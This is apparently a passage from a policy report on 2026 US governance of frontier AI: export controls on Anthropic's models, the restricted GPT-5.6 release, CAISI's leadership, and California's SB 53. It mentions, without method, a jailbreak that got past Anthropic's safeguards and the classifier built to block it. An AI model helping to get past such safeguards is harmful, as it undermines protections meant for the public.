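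Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed no unusual capability. Every other model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic had a stake in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Officials never publicly disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders cannot compare the two sides' evidence.

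On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. He attached a list of them and reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. The agencies were in effect clearing a commercial product the way they would clear a document. A source told Axios that Fable 5 had to wait for the Pentagon and the NSA, although other agencies were already satisfied.

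Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that Commerce may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. The letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

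Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. However, it raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had just treated as a national security problem.

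### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Cairncross's office and OSTP asked OpenAI to release the model only to customers the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Neither office could give OpenAI orders, but Commerce had shown two weeks earlier what might happen if a company refused.

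OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had known it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that in practice it shared names and the government gave feedback. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), put this more gently, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

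An unnamed source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that they would do the same for any model of that calibre. But a few days earlier, on 22 June, OpenAI had released an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that rivalled Mythos, with much less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). This may be because OpenAI was aiming its announcements that day at security companies and researchers. However, Commerce had restricted Mythos 5 even though it had also gone only to selected partners.

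CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. After the tests, a source told Axios on 7 July that the company had a "green light" for a broad release. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

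The official described the June order correctly, but the statement is hard to accept as an account of what happened. OpenAI evidently made the final decision, but a limited preview was not what it wanted. Altman had publicly called the preview "bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

### The framework that nobody published

Officials finished the voluntary framework at about the time the order required. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a draft in late July, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026). On 4 August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to the framework. The administration decided not to publish it.

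Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Nolan (2026) collected much of it in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. Nolan's source said that nobody had clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Companies may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release and should do so when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then examine it in a high-security environment that logs all access.

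During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", reportedly. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a large concession by companies that use unreleased models in their daily work. The word could also refer to government employees.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are apparently excluded from review. This might help the smaller companies that make them, since they avoid the delay. But some of those companies feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval, and they did not know whether they could submit their own models voluntarily. Smaller developers also suspected that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules in private. The exclusion also leaves a security gap, because the Chinese models that most worry US officials are open-weight. But Chinese companies would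 have little reason to submit their models voluntarily, so including open-weight models might not have achieved much.

People with different views on AI regulation criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work, so that people could question it. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still refusing to release information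 about the framework.

### One company and several parts of a government

Throughout these months the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a danger. Dean Ball, who drafted the AI Action Plan, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the company had signed a contract with the department in June 2024, under Biden. The two sides later fell out over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually keeps for foreign adversaries. Some sources date the declaration to February 2026 and others to March, probably because Hegseth announced it before the department formalized it.

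Other offices kept working with Anthropic. The company said that in the ten weeks before 30 June it had worked with Cairncross's office, OSTP, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies on the approach behind the June order. CAISI had an agreement to test its models. Four months after Trump told every agency to stop using Claude, Lutnick released Mythos 5 to his approved list, which included federal agencies. Fable 5's return still depended partly on the Pentagon, even while Lutnick and Bessent were helping to calm the dispute over it.

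These offices had different jobs, which explains some of the inconsistency. The Pentagon, as a customer, wanted no restrictions on how it used a product. The Treasury wanted to protect banks from hackers, and Commerce wanted to keep the models from foreign intelligence services. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, written that spring, before the June order, made a similar point about AI policy in general: one set of officials ran export controls, another had dismantled Biden's testing institute, and no framework connected their decisions.

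Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

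The majority's reasoning is in some tension with the events of June. Commerce let Fable 5 return after Anthropic changed the safeguards within two weeks. Anthropic made those changes using much the same control over its models that the Pentagon regarded as a threat. The two positions can be reconciled, although Anthropic had to satisfy both departments at once. An army may reasonably want a tool that its supplier cannot alter, while the public is safer if someone can quickly repair a model that millions of people use.

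### Is this licensing?

The June order and what officials did over the following two months compare as follows.

| Subject | Text of the June order | Practice, June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the models | The NSA's director designates them, using a classified benchmark | Commerce picked out Anthropic's models, and two White House offices approached OpenAI, before the framework existed |
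| Timing | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners receive the model | OpenAI: about a month of previews, then 13 days with approved customers only. Anthropic: controls three days after release |
| Early customers | Developers release models to trusted partners | The government approved around 20 for GPT-5.6 and more than 100 for Mythos 5 |
| Licensing | Nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance | Commerce required an export licence under a different law |
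| Running the framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA design it and consult Cairncross | Cairncross's office briefed the companies |
| Secrecy | The benchmark is classified | The whole framework is unpublished |

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, conceded that no single step created a licensing regime and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. But it argued that once the government had punished one company for refusing a request, every later request carried a threat. It also worried about favouritism, since a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

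Ball reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he also argued that AI companies earn back their costs in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Ball had a stake in this, since he was joining OpenAI around that time. But he was also criticising the administration whose AI plan he had written, and in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* he named the export controls as the administration's most glaring departure from the plan's spirit.

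A free-market think tank, a Democratic one and Ball all describe the same thing, so the description is probably not just partisan. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, went further at the end of June and spoke of an "almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The models he had in mind were all available within two weeks.

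In the administration's defence, a Commerce spokesman pointed out that the department had dealt with its concerns about Mythos 5 in two weeks, whereas making a formal rule can take many months. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting would have been reckless. Officials also need flexibility, because a fixed threshold can quickly become outdated, and Congress had given them no better tool. Some secrecy can also be justified, since hostile governments would learn from a published benchmark what American testers look for, and a developer might use it to train a model to score just below the line.

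These arguments do not justify everything the administration did. An emergency may excuse a sudden order, but the government could have published its reasons a week later. The need to hide test questions does not explain why companies left a briefing without a clear definition of the models it covered. Flexibility is less useful if companies are afraid to speak up. Industry representatives told Politico they hesitated to press the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls.

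Calling the licensing "de facto" is almost too mild for Anthropic's case, because Commerce legally required a licence between 12 and 30 June, and violations carried criminal penalties. OpenAI faced no formal requirement, but it behaved much like a licence applicant, delaying an open launch and letting officials vet its customers. It had fewer protections than most applicants, who can usually read the criteria and appeal.

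It is harder to judge whether the August framework works the same way. The best evidence would be a company that declined a review, released a powerful model anyway and suffered no consequences. Anthropic's experience is discouraging, because it had apparently cooperated with testing before releasing Fable 5, and its trouble began when it refused the next request.

Some critics want a real licensing power, with limits. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. The Atlantic Council's article proposes that CAISI examine the models and that Commerce restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. An emergency order would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. That finding would have to reach congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days without new evidence. Under those rules, Commerce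 might still have acted against Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but the committees would have received its reasons by 14 June.

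## Who directs the US testing centre and who coordinates policy

The Atlantic Council's proposal assumes that CAISI could write a finding its superiors did not want. By autumn 2026, outsiders could not easily tell who those superiors were. Formally, CAISI's director answers to the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who answers to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. But the White House had been giving the centre instructions since at least May, and in October it was planning to take over some of its senior staff.

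### A small centre that depends on goodwill

The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The Trump administration renamed the centre twice. The first new name, CAISI, dropped the word "safety". The second, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was evidently a result of Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026).

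CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, CNN reporter Gold put its funding at less than $15 million and its staff at roughly 30, a third as many as the British institute has.

The centre cannot require companies to submit models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed when three more companies joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies can also hire private testers, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role that leaves for government testers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only a government can properly measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information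 and might leak it.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, became director of CAISI. The administration dismissed him within days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment, while *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) attributed the dismissal to his past at Anthropic. Both explanations may be true, since Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court and anyone consulted would probably have objected. Telling officials beforehand would have prevented the surprise, which in Bendor and Hammond's terms was a failure to coordinate, but not the objection, which came from a conflict of aims.

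At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross, to manage the centre with him. The invitation became public only in October, when the news site The Information quoted a senior Commerce official. CNA carried a Reuters summary of the official's account. Lutnick may have been trying to ease tensions after the Burns affair, but the report does not include his reason.

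Gold's sources said that the White House then asked CAISI to take down its May announcement of new agreements because it would conflict with the executive order that Cairncross's office was drafting. That is hard to reconcile with the arrangement, because if Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI, he should have known about the agreements before the public did. Either he had not yet seriously taken up Lutnick's invitation, or the three managers were sharing little information with each other.

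The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings, according to Gold. A Commerce spokesperson declined to tell Axios why the June order left the centre out (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026).

Officials still needed people who could test a model. Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns at the end of April, held technical meetings in Washington after Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June. According to WIRED, his staff spent weeks working with Anthropic's engineers on the safeguards that let Fable 5 return. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews, which had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The June order had assigned the design of these reviews to other agencies, but the work apparently went back to Commerce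 because it had the testers.

Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the department gave no reason. Kahn linked the departure to a belief that CAISI had lost influence in the administration's power struggles, but this is an inference, and weeks of emergency negotiation with Anthropic might also have worn him out. Fall had come from MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, and had served in the Energy Department in Trump's first term, so he did not have Burns's political problem.

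His acting replacement was Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, who already ran NIST. The head of CAISI formally reports to the head of NIST, so Raman in effect reports to himself. In August, Representative Ro Khanna of California wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had no permanent director, and it still had none in November.

### The end of published evaluations

The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations that summer. AP does not give the date of the last one, but says that in August Congress began asking about the lack of publications. The Wilson Center's audit that month still listed a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, so the change was probably recent.

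Kimi K3 also shows why publication matters. In late July, officials were arguing about how harshly to penalise Chinese AI companies. Bessent threatened the companies with sanctions for copying American models. Lutnick then posted on X that his team had found Kimi K3 weaker than the leading American models on key benchmarks, and Sacks quickly cited him as proof that the "Kimi Panic" should stop. Lutnick may well have been right about the model, but if CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders will learn only the results a cabinet secretary finds useful and will be unable to check how his staff reached them.

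### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, AP reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals.

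These reports are more credible together than separately, because the White House official was defending the change and the former officials spoke anonymously, out of fear for others. They don't make clear who has formal authority over CAISI. It remains part of the Commerce Department, and nobody seems to have published a document transferring that authority. Staff who report formally to one office and informally to another may not know which to follow when the two disagree.

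Critics told AP that the White House might politicise judgements on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and might alter or mute findings that the AI industry disliked. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make those judgements. None of the critics quoted could point to a finding that officials had changed, but such a change would have been hard to spot without published reports.

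The critics probably overrate CAISI's earlier independence. Lutnick is as much a political appointee as Kratsios, and he had already used test results in a policy argument. But the staff would lose the distance that NIST, a scientific agency, puts between them and the people making decisions. Publishing test results may be a better safeguard, as in the road safety example AP described, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share what they find with the public. Superiors can pressure those researchers too, but they cannot easily hide it.

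The case for the move is that it would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is fairly convincing. In the spring, CAISI had the government's most relevant expertise but was not included in the meetings on how to use it, so its senior staff would be better placed if they worked for people who attend them. More money is less likely, because neither Kratsios nor Cairncross had a large budget to share and Congress decides CAISI's funding. The move would also take away about a tenth of the centre's staff of 30.

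Gold reported that some officials wanted to go further and proposed moving CAISI to another department or into the White House, or sending testing through the NSA, which already works with CAISI. Opponents of the NSA plan said that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would make it harder to work with companies.

### Coordination through the chief of staff

Nobody below the president had clear authority over AI policy, and the struggle over CAISI was one part of that wider problem. In the spring, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance attended meetings on Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that PYMNTS summarised. The talks after Trump cancelled the May signing seemed chaotic to both executives and officials, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is At War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. In June, Cairncross was holding technical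 meetings in Washington for the White House, while Fall was holding them for Commerce.

Officials met often but did not reach a common position. A senior White House official told WIRED in July that the dispute over Chinese models was "an argument with ten sides". Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross each took their departments' views straight to Wiles, who examined proposals before they reached Trump and whose decision was usually final. This settled individual disputes, but Wiles was a political strategist who had not usually handled AI policy day to day, and an official could persuade her in private without hearing the other departments' objections.

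People close to events disagreed about who had done what. Axios reported in June that Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's Fable 5 to Bessent. A month later, WIRED wrote that he had played "virtually no role" in restricting the company. He may have passed on the warning and left the rest to Lutnick, or his allies may have wanted to distance him from an unpopular decision.

The Commerce Department and OSTP had their own rivalry, although their heads were supposed to be managing CAISI together. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that it surfaced at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September. Kratsios of OSTP led the first day and interviewed Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg by video. Lutnick of Commerce led the second and stressed that his guests had come in person. One source dismissed OSTP as a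 shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's legal powers, and blamed poor coordination for Musk not attending in person. Another said that Musk had always planned to appear by video.

Kratsios told reporters "We're one team", and a White House spokesperson called the story fake news. A disagreement over who sat on which stage is weak evidence of a policy dispute. The remark about "thinkers" is more informative, because it matches Ball's account of OSTP as an office that can only advise. CAISI had the testers and agreements that OSTP lacked, so Kratsios had good reason to want a share of it.

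### The industry-funded standards body

Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded standards body offered a way around these departments. He published it on 14 July and based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) set out how it would work:

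1. The leading laboratories would pay for the body, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.
2. The body would keep updating a set of benchmarks that decided which models counted as frontier models, whatever country they came from and whether or not their weights were public.
3. Developers would at first submit those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber and biological abilities and of deception.
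4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. It would have done much of CAISI's job with far more money. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan that would put the SEC in charge, and that Wiles was reviewing it. The idea seemed so likely to succeed that former officials of the NSA and NIST, the two institutions with the strongest claims to do the testing, were soon advising on the details (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

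The heads of the other laboratories also wanted outside testing, but disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their plans. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. He nevertheless called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful", as did Musk.

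Critics doubted that a body funded by companies would be strict with them. FINRA's history gave them some evidence. Kahn cited a consultancy, SLCG, which found that in its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, FINRA labelled none, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it had a reason to find FINRA lax. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews, but wanted a clear timetable for making them compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Start-ups worried that the largest laboratories would write rules only they could afford to follow.

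The plan stalled over the summer, after officials presented it to Trump and the companies in mid-August. Trump telephoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg had opposed the idea. Someone else with knowledge of the call said he had asked only that Trump appoint people who shared his light-touch views, according to a summary of Politico's report in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*.

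Some of the July support also turned out to be weak. Sacks had said the plan had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier models. By September he was telling G20 ministers that he opposed any new regulatory body because plenty of laws already applied to AI. His two statements are consistent if he supported the body only while he feared something stricter. Officials were still weighing the plan in September against a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. Neither option would have given a government office the power to stop a release.

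### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump chose a committee of officials instead. On 4 October, a few days after technology executives signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves, he announced a Super Intelligence Force on his social network, Truth Social. CNN (2026) listed its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
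- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management and a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz

Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent are also members. The group answers to Trump and the chief of staff.

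Trump's post is the closest thing the Force has to a charter. In it, he told the group to coordinate the government's work on AI so that America stays ahead, and to handle relations with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The Force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. It is also expected to examine how companies report breaches and hacks, and how agencies could respond better with their existing powers. If the period began on the day of the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

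Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross, who were supposed to be running CAISI, are not among the Force's leaders. The leaders include Michael, who according to Curi shares Sacks's worry that regulation would slow the laboratories down or reduce competition. Bessent, on the other side, had worked with Wiles to encourage some oversight. So the Force put both sides on one committee without settling their disagreement. Kupor told Curi that everything in Washington was political and that people had different views, but he insisted there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win.

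Clayton has less legal power over the Force than over the intelligence agencies, although his supporters expected him to unite it as he does them. Congress gave the director of national intelligence a legal role in those agencies' budgets, whereas the Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton can ask Lutnick to change an export control but cannot change it himself. He does have a useful connection to the NSA, the intelligence agency that designates covered models.

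Kupor has given the best public indication of where the work is heading. In a 12 October interview, summarised in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors might report to companies' boards while officials kept the ability to verify the results and take enforcement action. CAISI is the obvious office to verify them. The same day, The Information reported the plan to remove three of CAISI's senior officials.

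The White House told AP that Trump had also commissioned a report on the risks the Force is studying from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. An official who dislikes the Force's conclusions may therefore be able to cite the council's instead. Sacks and Kratsios lead the council. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted only one scientist among the council's first 13 members, with the rest technology executives and investors.

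### The changes of November

Within weeks, Wiles and Cairncross, two of the people around whom this system had developed, were gone. Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff, and one of his first tasks was to remove Cairncross, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. A person familiar with the decision said that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Senators had raised the same objection before they confirmed him, so it does not explain the timing. Banks, airlines and federal agencies had recently suffered outages when they installed patches for software flaws that AI had found, and Democrats, who were about to take control of Congress, said that the administration had been slow to explain the outages.

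Cairncross had also lost his patron when Wiles left. His successor, Kirsten Davies, has the technical background he lacked, having been the Pentagon's chief information officer and, before that, a senior cybersecurity executive at Unilever and other companies. Neither the White House nor Commerce seems to have said whether she takes over his share of responsibility for CAISI.

On 25 November, the White House announced that it would put its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, and that it was hiring more experts for them. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, MeriTalk reported. This hiring partly reversed the administration's own cuts, but figures cited in Congress six days before the announcement put CISA nearly 1,000 employees below its January 2025 level.

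The table compares what each office could do in early December with how its position had changed since September.

| Office | Main power over frontier models | Change since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Export controls; CAISI's tests and agreements | White House plan to move three senior CAISI officials |
| OSTP | Advice | Kratsios due to supervise those officials |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advice; a right to be consulted under the June order | New director; White House cyber teams to move under the two councils |
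| Treasury | Clearinghouse for software flaws | Bessent joined the Force |
| Pentagon | Choice of military suppliers | Michael became one of the Force's leaders |
| NSA | Designation of covered models | Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, leads the Force |
| Super Intelligence Force | Recommendations | New |

By this count, the October announcement added a centre and removed none, since every department kept the powers it had used against the others. The November reorganisation might eventually remove one if the two councils absorb the cyber director's policy work, but Congress created that office, so the White House cannot abolish it by announcement. The Force may not intend to concentrate authority either. Kupor told Curi that one outcome may be to divide AI regulation among several federal agencies.

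## US states: an expert group in California and AI councils elsewhere

Congress had still not overridden state AI laws by the autumn of 2026, as Gaikwad and colleagues note, so states kept making their own. California's laws matter most for frontier models because many of the leading developers are headquartered there. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a large model, build in a way to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee these rules.

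Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the matter was urgent but said any rules had to be based on empirical evidence and able to change with the technology, according to *SB 53* (2025), a summary by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses for senators voting on the bill's successor.

### The governor's experts

Newsom then asked three people for a report: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Scholars from their institutions wrote most of it. One was Deborah Raji, who had warned in 2023 that licensing would entrench large companies.

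The group circulated a draft on 18 March 2025. The draft's named reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner of CSET and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for Governance of AI, the British nonprofit that Senator Cruz had singled out a few months earlier. So the group overlapped with the network around Biden's AI rules, but it also included people who distrusted parts of that network's programme.

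*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in its final form on 17 June, took no position on any bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on what developers know about their models, because they know the most, but that others must be able to check it. Much of the argument rests on history. Tobacco and oil companies had good internal research on the harm their products did, but told the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives, but thought the companies disclosed too little. They cited an index, which Bommasani had led, on which major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks.

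### What the law kept

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Recommendation in the report | SB 53 as enacted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish how they assess and reduce risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation | Adopted |
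| Developers publish the tests they ran before release, and say who ran them | A public report with each new model, in more detail from large developers | Adopted |
| Outsiders independently check developers' claims | No compulsory audits | Dropped |
| A legal safe harbour for outside researchers who test models | None | Dropped |
| Protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Protection for "covered employees" who report catastrophic risks | Adopted |
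| Compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition at first | The same, with a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | Adopted |
| No threshold based on computing power alone, and none based on general measures of company size | Computing power, plus revenue for the heaviest duties | Altered |
| A way to update thresholds, or replace them | The Department of Technology recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides | Altered |
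| Disclosure of where training data came from and how people use the models | Nothing new, though an earlier state law covers some training data | Dropped |

The law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee noted that the law sets no standard for the disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company with a minimal framework could comply by following it. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, and the governor's experts called outside assessment essential, but this law does not require it. Large developers must only disclose whether they used outside assessors.

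The revenue test departs only partly from the report's advice. Bommasani and colleagues warned against general measures of company size because a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. But they also wrote that a revenue threshold may be right if the aim is to spare start-ups, which was evidently the legislators' aim.

The narrow definition of an incident may also exclude near misses, which reporting systems in aviation and other fields collect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the incidents that developers must report include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A developer that regained control before anyone was hurt might have nothing to report.

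### What legislators, campaigners and companies added

The experts' report came out after SB 53 was introduced but before it became law. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), ten weeks before the experts released a draft. The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to none on 28 May. Amendments in the Assembly later added the duty to publish safety frameworks, and the Senate approved the amended bill by 29 to 8 on 13 September, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Some senators who had supported the early version apparently found the new duties harder to accept.

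Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In a letter of support, the Secure AI Project and its allies matched the bill to the report passage by passage, and said that some of what the bill required in a safety framework came from the Stanford index that Bommasani and colleagues had cited. This was shrewd, because a governor who had vetoed one bill for lacking evidence would find it awkward to veto another that quoted the experts he had chosen. Most of the matches hold up, but the letter focuses on what the bill took from the report and passes over the safe harbour.

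The experts had little influence on at least one part of SB 53. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which Wiener had already proposed in SB 1047. The University of California, which might run the cluster, supported the bill.

The letter also contains traces of an earlier draft, in which developers sent incident reports to the attorney general, who could change by regulation which developers the law covered. In the enacted version, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's scope. The public papers do not show who asked for these changes. One possible reason is cost, because the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, had said it would need eight more staff at about $2 million a year and could not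 absorb the cost. Companies also had reason to prefer a definition that only the legislature could change.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and several other business associations opposed the bill, while unions, the state Democratic Party and many AI safety groups supported it. The staff analysis lists none of the leading laboratories on either side. Such lists show who took a public position through that channel, but they are a poor guide to what companies asked for in private.

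### How much easier the influence is to trace

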